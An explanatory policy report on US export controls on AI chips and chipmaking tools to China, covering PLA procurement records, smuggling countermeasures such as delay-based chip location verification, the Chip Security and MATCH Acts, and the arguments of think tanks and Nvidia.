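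Some opponents of chip sales would still allow rentals. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung, a former US intelligence officer, proposes that US cloud companies lease compute to China instead of selling it chips. The United States permanently loses control of a chip once it is sold, whereas a data centre's owner can cut off a customer in a crisis. The cutoff would be incomplete, though, because a Chinese developer would keep any model it had already trained on rented chips. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS reviews large rentals to Chinese companies case by case, so it can allow or block them.

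The campaign regained attention in November, after reports that a Chinese spying operation had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) urged lawmakers to take advantage of the opportunity. By 3 December, Congress was considering limits on chip sales, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

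### Chinese military use of US chips

Both letters emphasise the danger that US chips will strengthen the PLA. The PLA almost certainly wants AI. FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the PLA's doctrine of "intelligentized warfare", in which AI would help to coordinate precision strikes on an enemy's command centres. The PLA also uses AI to plan logistics and to simulate battles for officers without combat experience. CSET researchers read thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick use these requests to argue for tighter limits.

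The data company WireScreen conducted the largest search specifically for chips, examining more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that over 540 of them name specific AI chips. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, traces a network of 374 companies involved in the trade. Nearly half of the requests for specific models were for two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the A800.

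The company's evidence does not fully support its headline. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, the records show what military units asked for and who bid, but not whether controlled chips arrived. The period they cover also starts more than three years before the first AI chip controls, so some requests may have been for chips that US companies could still sell to most of China.

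More recent records are more specific. In *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for about $123,000 in October 2026. The university does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Earlier in the year, its cybersecurity school rented servers with eight H200s each under two seven-month contracts, and another institute paid to use at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid simulations. Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can deliver before they announce an award, so the chips probably existed. The records contain little about how they got to China.

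In *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian (2026) regard such documents as proof "beyond dispute" of illegal shipments and of purchases by the Chinese military. That conflates several things, since a defence university is not a military unit and the two H200s went to the university's management school. Still, missile and aircraft designers do the sort of fluid simulations described, and a university on the Entity List should not have had the chips without a licence.

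Huang has said that China's military does not rely on Nvidia's chips, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The quantities are small. Where the records give a number, the university's purchases and rentals come to about 60 chips, less than a tenth of the cluster that BIS now calls "significant". The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* put the average contract that military-linked and blacklisted buyers awarded to Nvidia's partner companies in China at about $250,000, though it is not clear from the records that every contract included Nvidia products. Public tenders presumably leave out the most secret programmes, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

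The case for denying chips to the PLA is weaker if it needs only a few hundred, or even a few thousand, because no export control will stop it from getting that many. One percent of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be 6,600. A national ban can't stop a purchase of two chips, and stopping such purchases is a poor reason to give up sales of several hundred thousand.

The stronger version of the military argument concerns the AI models that civilian companies train. Training these models does take tens of thousands of chips, and the PLA can use a finished model without owning the chips used to train it. This is why the signatories of the 2025 letter quoted a State Department statement that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. Limiting the total number of chips in China could therefore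 make the PLA's AI worse even if it received every chip it ordered for itself. However, the evidence that the PLA benefits this way is weaker than the procurement records, and the effect of the controls depends heavily on how far military tasks need the best models. The controls make little difference for tasks that a freely downloadable model can do.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A newer premise is that if AI can do much of the work of AI research, a country with better AI will improve its AI faster, and a modest lead today could become decisive. Amodei raised this possibility in a January 2025 essay on export controls, and it has since become a common reason for treating the next few years as critical.

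Suppose a US developer is a year ahead of a Chinese one, and each advances one step a year. Once a developer reaches a certain level, its AI starts to help with research, and its pace doubles every year. After reaching that level, the US developer takes two steps in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. The Chinese developer follows the same path a year later. It stays a year behind, but the gap in steps grows from one to two, then four, then eight.

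Chips matter in this example because a developer needs compute to run its AI researchers and test their ideas. With fewer chips, the Chinese developer would speed up more slowly and fall more than a year behind. Inference chips such as the H20 would also matter more than they used to, because the AI researchers would run on them.

If the lead becomes decisive within a few years, the controls only need to last that long, which answers the standard objection that China will eventually learn to make good chips. Sales today would also do much more harm than the same sales in ten years.

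A lead in AI may not prove decisive. Research may slow down at steps AI can't speed up, such as experiments that need months of computing. A follower can also catch up by copying, through published papers, stolen weights or distillation, and a bigger gap gives it more to copy. Even a very large gap is decisive only if the leader can use it to gain a lasting advantage, such as a defence against cyberattack that the follower can't get past, before the follower reaches the same level a year or two later. A government that believed it was about to fall permanently behind would also have a stronger motive to steal models, or to threaten the factories in Taiwan on which the US lead depends.

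The value of withholding chips also depends on when AI transforms research. It could be large if this happens while Huawei still makes 1–2% as much computing power as its US rivals. If it happens only after China has built a strong chip industry, the controls will have delayed China's developers during years that turned out not to be critical, and the United States will have used up its leverage early.

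## The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the case for enforceable controls

Feith and his allies treat smuggling as one of several gaps in export controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has focused its chip work mainly on smuggling since 2023, when the institute grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit.

IAPS's *Compute Policy* lists eight people working on the subject. Two of them used to work at BIS, and the associate director used to head AI policy at the British Treasury. Others have backgrounds in programming and data science. The institute operates mostly remotely and runs a fellowship for newcomers to the field, which two of the eight came through. The 2025 fellows spent two weeks in Washington and could then stay or work from another country. Tao Burga, who worked on chip proposals with IFP and CNAS through the institute,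 is now at IFP.

### How concern about AI risk leads to chips

IAPS says it looks for practical policies to address the challenges of advanced AI. Its researchers assessed how well the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan addressed the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can. They also describe compute as a strategic resource, as oil and steel capacity once were.

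If governments can count and locate chips, they can keep them from people likely to misuse them, protect a national lead, and check whether other countries are keeping their agreements. If several countries agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, for example, each would want to know that the others had no large undeclared data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, suggests that regulators could use location data to find big clusters of chips and roughly estimate the size of the models trained on them. As a benchmark, it cites an October 2023 executive order, since revoked, that required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed.

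The China-focused institutes have little need for that kind of monitoring. Feith and FDD want the United States to have far more compute than China because China is a rival. IAPS also cares about chips because advanced AI could be dangerous whoever builds it. Some of the motives Brass and Aarne list for faking a chip's location have little to do with China, such as avoiding a remote shutdown by regulators or evading a tax that would make developers pay for the safety risks they impose on others. Brass and Aarne also hope that better tracking would reduce the need for bans and licence requirements that cover whole countries.

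In its more recent work, though, the institute sounds much like the China hawks. It argues in a 2025 article that the United States must strengthen its chip controls if it is serious about outcompeting China in AI. That aim is in some tension with reaching an agreement with China. An agreement would be easier to verify if Chinese developers used chips that both sides could check, but a ban pushes them towards Huawei's chips, which US regulators do not control. Beijing would also be unlikely to trust a checking system that Washington runs.

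### The institute's papers on chips

In the institute's first major report on the subject, *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (2023), Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird examined how smugglers might move chips on a large scale and in what quantities. IAPS says the report proposed six countermeasures. Grunewald then worked on a follow-up paper led by Tim Fist, who was at CNAS at the time.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne and Fist wrote with Caleb Withers of CNAS, shifted the focus from customs and paperwork to the chips themselves. It introduced the idea of *on-chip governance*, the use of security features on a chip to enforce rules about who may use it and how. One such feature is an operating licence that the chip has to renew regularly to avoid being shut down or slowed. A milder version would slow only the chip's links to other chips, making it much less useful for training a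 large model but still able to do smaller jobs.

The location paper, published later in 2024, proposes something much less ambitious, a way to find out roughly where a chip is. Another study examines whether powerful gaming cards undermine the controls. These cards do much the same arithmetic as AI chips, so a large enough stockpile could partly replace the chips. The study works through three stockpiling scenarios and the AI capabilities each might allow.

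In 2025 the institute worked with CNAS to update its list of countermeasures against smuggling. It also proposed paying whistleblowers who report illegal exports, modelling the idea on a programme at the US securities regulator. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to set up such a programme at BIS, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). IAPS has also studied how to protect AI data centres from spies and saboteurs, and in January 2026 it published an analysis of the new H200 rules. Grunewald and the Foundation for American Innovation's Samuel Hammond have argued for a bigger BIS budget.

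### How location verification works

When an exporter ships chips to Malaysia, BIS cannot reliably tell whether they stay there. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald said that smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a third country, relabel them and send them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

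GPS looks like the obvious solution, and it can be accurate to about three metres. But its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and Brass and Aarne say that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. They recommend measuring the delay in a chip's replies instead:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The server signs the message so that the chip can tell it is genuine.
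2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its silicon and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
4. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. So if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

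$$d_{\max} = 200 \times \frac{t}{2}$$

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought the chip and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from Singapore. The nearest part of China, leaving aside some small islands in the South China Sea, is Hainan, almost 2,000 kilometres away. A chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

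Slow routers and indirect cables can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can't look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. So the method is good at showing that a chip is not in China and much worse at showing exactly where it is. Brass and Aarne put its precision at 10 to 1,000 kilometres. They recommend adding the anti-smuggling check to chips as soon as possible, but think a system for locating any chip anywhere needs more research.

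A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer in the chip's place, but it would not have the secret key. It could forward the number to the real chip in China, but the extra distance would make the reply detectably slower. Otherwise, the smuggler would have to extract the keys. Burga argues in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that extracting them from thousands of chips, and forging replies with the right timing, may be feasible only for government-backed groups.

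Brass and Aarne also worry about "dark fibre", private cable without the congestion of the public internet. A chip using it could appear closer to a server than it is if the system calculates distance from typical internet speeds. At an assumed 100 kilometres per millisecond, for example, a chip in Hainan on a fast private line could reply in 20 milliseconds and appear to be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. Using the full fibre speed in the calculation prevents this, but chips in permitted locations with slow connections will then fail the test more often unless there is a server nearby. Verification is harder still in places close to China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could confirm that a chip is outside China only if the reply took little more than a millisecond.

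The easiest way to evade the system is to take the chip offline. Burga responds that a chip that stops replying is itself suspicious, so BIS would know where to look. That would be a big improvement on what BIS knows now, but someone would still have to investigate, and the chip would keep working in the meantime. The method also wouldn't catch a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are exactly where their owner says they are.

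The cost is small. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer later reported a much higher estimate from the institute, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The 2024 figure presumably covers only a few servers around China, since $1 million would pay for ten of them for four years. On either estimate, one server costs about as much per year as a single H100 at the price Burga gives.

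### What the Chip Security Act would require

BIS had shown interest in the method before Congress took it up. Its January 2025 AI diffusion rule, since abandoned, created a programme for trusted data centre operators. Operators had to be able to show that their chips had not left the country, and the rule named delay-based verification as one way to do so.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would have given exporters 180 days to equip controlled chips with location verification. It would also have required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or had been tampered with. A second phase would have added stronger protections.

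Lawmakers then gave the Commerce Department more choice of mechanism. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, allows periodic on-site audits, periodic certifications by a US company that keeps control of the chips, replies to a landmark server, or anything else the department approves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar text on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro had been indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to that indictment.

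The March text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and requires this only "to the maximum extent practicable". In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a year is too long and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the text does seem to allow this. The bigger weakness is that the department could meet the requirement without using delay-based verification. Audits can confirm that chips are in a building on the day of the visit, whereas a server can check them every hour.

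On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Act, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, and that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

In 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

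The chip industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups called the bill's requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. In March 2026 the association described them as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Some critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years.

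Supporters reply that the chips already have the necessary hardware. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, says Nvidia's documents show that its chips carry the necessary key. He told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia would need only to update the firmware, the basic software that runs on a chip. By one IAPS estimate, this could take as little as six months. Researchers have also demonstrated location verification on H100s, using ordinary servers rented from Google.

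Nvidia seems to have agreed in private that chip tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the Act, said that the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put it in writing, but IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though it is unclear whether Nvidia's tool would work against an owner determined to cheat.

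A more serious objection is that foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can track, and may turn to Huawei instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure. Burga thinks tracking could help sales, because the United States could allow more exports to countries such as Malaysia if it knew the chips would stay there. He proposed letting a company in a less trusted country import only 200 H100s a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. The exemption he wanted to amend was part of the diffusion rule, but BIS could offer a similar bargain in the five countries where it began requiring licences in November 2026. Burga would not offer this bargain to China, because a government with physical access to the chips might get around the security features.

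Nvidia objects on security grounds that chips should have no "kill switches" or "backdoors", hidden ways to disable a chip or get into it. Critics of tracking cite the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan to build a backdoor into encrypted communications. These objections do not apply to delay-based verification, because a landmark server receives no information about the data on a chip and cannot turn it off. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch either.

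But customers also have to consider the stricter controls that might follow. Brass and Aarne themselves discuss "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location, much as some printers reject cartridges from another region. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to what Nvidia is warning about, and an attacker who took over the licensing system could shut down large numbers of chips at once.

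## The Foundation for American Innovation and the conservative case

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) also wants chips kept from China, but its interest grew out of the technology-minded right rather than concern about AI risk. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, whose founders held events to bring technologists and Washington politicians together. It later became Lincoln Network, and took its present name in April 2023. Its main office is now in Washington. *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (Graves and Johnson, 2023) lists competition with China and government modernisation among FAI's research themes.

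Several of the foundation's early staff came from free-market and conservative institutions. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, Zach Graves had worked at the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, both of which favour limited government. Dan Lips had worked at the Heritage Foundation and for a Senate committee.

FAI lets its staff disagree in public and generally takes no positions as an institution, so the views on chips associated with it are those of a few individuals. The most active is Samuel Hammond, an economist who now directs its AI policy work and signed the July 2025 letter against H20 sales. Dean Ball, a senior fellow, helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while working at the White House.

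David Cowan, a non-resident fellow, argues in Compact's *Nvidia Is a National Security Risk* that the government should steer large companies towards national interests, continue the Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia and use antitrust law to make room for start-ups. Aaron Ginn, who co-founded the organisation and moved to its board in 2022, thinks export controls have backfired. He said in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn* (2025) that they forced Chinese developers to become very efficient, while US developers felt little pressure to cut the cost of inference. Ginn also attacked the controls in a newspaper article. CNAS replied in The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) that they were "a strategic speed bump", never intended as a wall.

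### Why people who favour markets support a ban

Free-market conservatives do not usually want the government to stop a US company from selling its best product. American Compass, a conservative think tank more sceptical of free trade than most, offers them an economic reason to make an exception for AI chips. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* accepts that trade normally benefits both sides, but only when the buyer and seller bear the full costs of the deal. Nvidia does not bear the cost of a stronger Chinese military, so its willingness to sell is a poor guide to the national interest. That cost is the externality in Ding and Dafoe's definition of a strategic asset. Someone can accept this argument for AI chips and still want the government to leave most other markets alone.

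American Compass also draws on the history of trade with China since about 2000. It says China acquires a foreign technology, develops its own version, uses subsidies to drive out competitors and then turns its dominance into political leverage. Its examples are solar panels, where China has more than 80% of the market, and rare earths, where it does 90% of the processing. It concludes that US firms cannot keep China "addicted" to their products, because China would use chips bought today only until its own were ready. It adds that large US cloud companies are already designing their own chips to avoid relying on Nvidia, so China would surely do the same.

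The history supports a ban on tools better than a ban on chips. A Chinese company that buys a production line learns how to make the product, whereas one that buys an H200 gets computing power but very little manufacturing knowledge. The bridge argument doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on what China can do with the computing power while it waits.

American Compass wants to ban sales and rentals of all data centre chips to Chinese companies, along with any other chip above certain limits. It describes those limits as close to the existing controls, but they include the memory bandwidth threshold from the first version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would rule out the H20.

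The Heritage Foundation, the best-known conservative think tank of the three, makes a more traditional security argument. In *Trump Must Protect American AI From China*, Smith and Burack (2025) describe AI as decisive in a "New Cold War". They concede that export controls are often violated and may work only for a time, but think a delay of at least a few years would be valuable during a critical period for AI. They also want US chips to spread to trusted countries, under a better version of the abandoned diffusion rule. They worry about the Gulf states because G42, the Emirati technology giant, has close ties to Huawei and other blacklisted Chinese companies. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced he would allow H200 sales to China, Smith (2025) called the idea "a colossal mistake" in *Don't Feed the Beast*.

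### The case for a better-funded BIS

FAI has long been interested in state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A ban that officials cannot enforce costs law-abiding exporters sales and leaves the market to smugglers. *Spreadsheets vs. Smugglers*, an April 2024 FAI article by Hammond and Erich Grunewald of IAPS, is about this problem.

Analysts at the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the Bureau of Industry and Security's inflation-adjusted budget for its core work had barely changed in over a decade, while yearly licence applications had doubled to 40,000. Since 2022 the bureau also had to handle sanctions on Russia and the new chip controls. A senior official joked that his staff spent 100% of their time on Russia, another 100% on China and another 100% on everything else.

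BIS's budget that year was $191 million, or less than $4,800 per application even if none of it went to catching smugglers. The bureau had two Mandarin speakers, up from one the year before. At one point, only one employee could operate the system for publishing rules in the Federal Register. Exports of controlled AI chips were forecast to more than triple within three years.

Hammond and Grunewald asked Congress to grant BIS's request for $223 million. They put the $32 million increase at a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Alternatively, Congress could let BIS charge a fee for some licence applications, an idea from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so that its income would grow with its workload. Above all, they thought BIS needed better technology. Its agents were relying on Google searches and large spreadsheets, when machine learning and commercial data could help them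 process applications and spot suspicious shipments as they happened.

The fee would work better for case-by-case licensing than for a ban. Companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal, so the strictest controls would bring in the least money when smuggling was likely to be most profitable. The argument for a bigger budget is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how many chips China should get. Even someone who wants to sell H200s to China under strict conditions needs officials to check that those conditions are met.

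### Ball's testimony on chipmaking tools

In November 2025 Ball testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee about the machines that make chips. These machines matter to the debate because if the United States withholds chips but lets China buy the machines, it gives Chinese chipmakers both a protected market and the means to supply it.

The most important are the lithography machines, which print the circuits. A standard formula gives the smallest feature that a machine can print in one pass:

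$$\text{smallest feature} \approx k \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the printing process. With *k* at about 0.3, an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and has an aperture of 0.33, can print features as small as about 12 nanometres. An immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, the older type, uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It puts water between the lens and the silicon to raise the aperture to 1.35, but the smallest features it can print are about 43 nanometres.

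The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and makes almost all immersion DUV machines. Ball credits Trump with persuading the Dutch government in 2019 to block EUV sales to China, which many people regard as the biggest obstacle to advanced Chinese chipmaking. Chinese factories have got round the restriction in part by printing each fine layer in several slightly offset passes on DUV machines.

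Using several passes to make a chip layer takes more machine time and causes more faults. American Compass cites expert estimates that 30–50% of finished chips work in China, compared with over 90% in US allies. If a layer needs three passes instead of one, and 40% of the finished chips work instead of 90%, the factory needs nearly seven times as much machine time for that layer per working chip. So the number of DUV machines in China limits how many AI chips it can make. American Compass, citing a House committee's investigation, reports that China accounted for 70% of ASML's DUV sales in 2024.

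In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) said that Huawei's chips and China's high-bandwidth memory depend on Dutch chipmaking machines. The Dutch government restricts many models but lets some Chinese firms buy others, such as the NXT:1980i, to make older kinds of chips. Ball said the firms then stockpile these machines or move them to advanced production lines.

Ball described two other gaps. The first is that US toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA mostly cannot sell advanced equipment to Chinese chipmakers, but Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell them tools that do the same job. Foreign competitors' sales to China jumped after the US controls took effect. The United States loses revenue without stopping the technology from reaching China, which he called "the worst of both worlds". The second gap is that Chinese companies can buy many specialised parts, including some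 for EUV machines, and use them to build their own equipment.

Ball recommended diplomacy and, if that did not work soon, using the foreign direct product rule to extend US controls to foreign tools. He also asked whether the allies should let China dominate older chips, but left that question to the committee. Shortages of those chips held up car production during the pandemic, and China has already used its control of rare earths as leverage.

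Ball was much more cautious about controls on AI chips. He said he was not there to discuss whether they were wise, but warned that they could make Nvidia and AMD lose the worldwide base of developers that their lead depends on. Someone can support limits on chipmaking tools and still doubt the chip controls, because limits on tools protect Nvidia's position in China, while a ban on chip sales gives that position up. Ball noted that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, recognised the danger of DUV sales. Sacks was also a leading advocate of spreading US chips around the world.

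### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, follows Ball's sequence of diplomacy, then compulsion. American Compass had proposed a similar approach that would reward cooperating allies with help on critical minerals.

The original bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip firms as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a different version later that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) instead requires US agencies to draw up lists of chokepoint tools and of factories making advanced chips. When deciding what counts as a chokepoint, the agencies must consider whether China or another country of concern makes comparable equipment in high volume. They must also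 consider parts, such as lasers, optics and DUV light sources, which would address one of the gaps Ball identified.

The committee's text gives allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days, to adopt controls with the same practical effect as US controls. The Commerce Department must then apply US controls to the tools of any country that has not done so. It can claim authority over a foreign tool that contains any amount of controlled US content. If the country later adopts its own controls, the department can lift the US ones.

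*Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that the version in the annual defence bill, which lawmakers released on 8 December 2026, shortens the deadline to 150 days. It exempts foreign-owned factories in China, and its rules expire after five years. McGuire said in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that this text was softer than the original but would still stop sales of several critical tools that China can buy now.

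The Act would also require a licence to service equipment at Chinese chip factories. This may matter more than the limits on new sales because it affects machines China already has. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories full-time to adjust machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without these engineers.

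ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would stop. Most of the engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and Chinese firms or unauthorised suppliers could make some of the parts. Chinese etching and deposition tools, which carve and add layers of material, are already nearly good enough for advanced chips. Lithography is the exception, and if ASML's machines broke down for good, China might be unable to make advanced chips for some years.

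Allies strongly object to the Act's reach. The Dutch trade minister flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it, and ASML has told Dutch legislators that it could provoke Chinese retaliation. ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered US companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. This time, the Netherlands and Japan have had years of negotiation and warning, and losing tool sales threatens them less than losing a gas supply would have threatened Western Europe. Even so, the Act needs these countries to cooperate while threatening to overrule them.

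### The August 2026 letter and access to Republican offices

On 27 August 2026 Hammond, Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, Heritage's lobbying affiliate, wrote to the two most senior Republicans in the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), asked for three bills in the final defence bill. All three had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by large margins:

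| Bill | Purpose | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Limits on chip sales | 42–2 |
| Chip Security Act | Checks on where chips are | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | Allied controls on chipmaking tools | 36–8 |

They argued that the United States should not sell advanced compute to an adversary because it brings economic advantages and strengthens intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. They added that legal sales to China take scarce chips from US and allied buyers. In their view, the existing controls had helped the US lead in AI but had serious gaps. They cited reports that the Chinese developer of the Kimi K3 model had trained it on banned Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. If those reports are right, they show that Chinese developers value the chips and that the controls failed to keep them out of China.

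In its letter two months earlier, FDD Action had also asked for bills on remote access and distillation. The conservative groups asked only for three measures that had already cleared a House committee, and they pointed out that the Senate had reportedly included all three in its own defence bill. That made their request easier for House leaders to grant.

In the letter, Hammond and his co-signatories present support for the bills as loyalty to Trump's programme. They quote the AI Action Plan, which describes denying compute to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security, and urge the leaders to join "the wider conservative coalition". This approach probably helped these groups reach Republican offices that were less open to groups concerned with AI risk, which often want safety rules for US developers. IAPS had linked its location checks to a Biden executive order that Trump later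 revoked, and to possible agreements with other countries. Hammond and his co-signatories asked Republicans to be tougher on China, which most already wanted, without asking them to accept that AI itself is dangerous or to regulate US AI developers.

Personal ties presumably helped too. Ball had worked on the plan that the letter quotes, and Heritage has been close to Republican politicians for decades. The 2024 article, which Hammond co-wrote, also let IAPS present its work on smuggling to conservative readers.

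The committee votes show that the bills already had broad support from both parties, so access mattered most with the House leaders, who had a large say in whether the bills went into the defence bill. It is hard to tell how much the letter influenced them, because hawkish institutes such as FDD and Hudson were lobbying for the same bills.

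## The case for selling chips, and the case for narrower controls

Nvidia and its allies also regard AI chips as strategic, but they think the United States gains most when the rest of the world uses American ones. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that winning the AI competition was "imperative for our national security" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, and he wants the United States to get the most advanced chips first and to get more of them than any other country.

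Feith would agree that US buyers should come first, but he sees a chip's strategic value in its computing power, which he thinks China should not have. Huang sees the value in the software and habits that buyers adopt with the chip, and so thinks a chip that nobody abroad uses does little for US power.

Huang did not ask the senators to approve any particular sale to China. He had been blunter on a call with investors in May 2025, when he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition strengthened them abroad. Senator Ruben Gallego read the line back to him at the hearing, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026).

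### What sales to China are meant to achieve

If a Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia chips buys from Huawei instead, it gives Huawei money for research and complaints from demanding users, both of which help Huawei improve its chips. Huawei can then sell the improved chips in other countries. In R Street Institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, Mark Dalton, a former planner at a US Navy research centre, says that controls give Chinese companies "an imperative" to develop their own chips, which then become standard in China and in the countries that buy Chinese technology. He admits that this sounds unintuitive, but thinks lifting restrictions on more advanced Nvidia chips would help the United States in the long run. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, made a similar case in November 2026, according to *Keeping NVIDIA Chips Out of China Could Be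 a Gift to Beijing* (Bolt, 2026).

Earlier US controls give this argument some support. According to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, foreign companies were displacing US software makers at the start of the internet age until the government lifted its restrictions. In the early 2000s, the United States tried to limit sales of high-performance processors to China, which encouraged China to build its own chip industry. The software case is a weak parallel because many teams around the world could write the restricted programs, while very few companies can make a good AI chip. The processor case is closer, but it also shows that China's push to make its own chips began before the current controls, a point FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) relies on.

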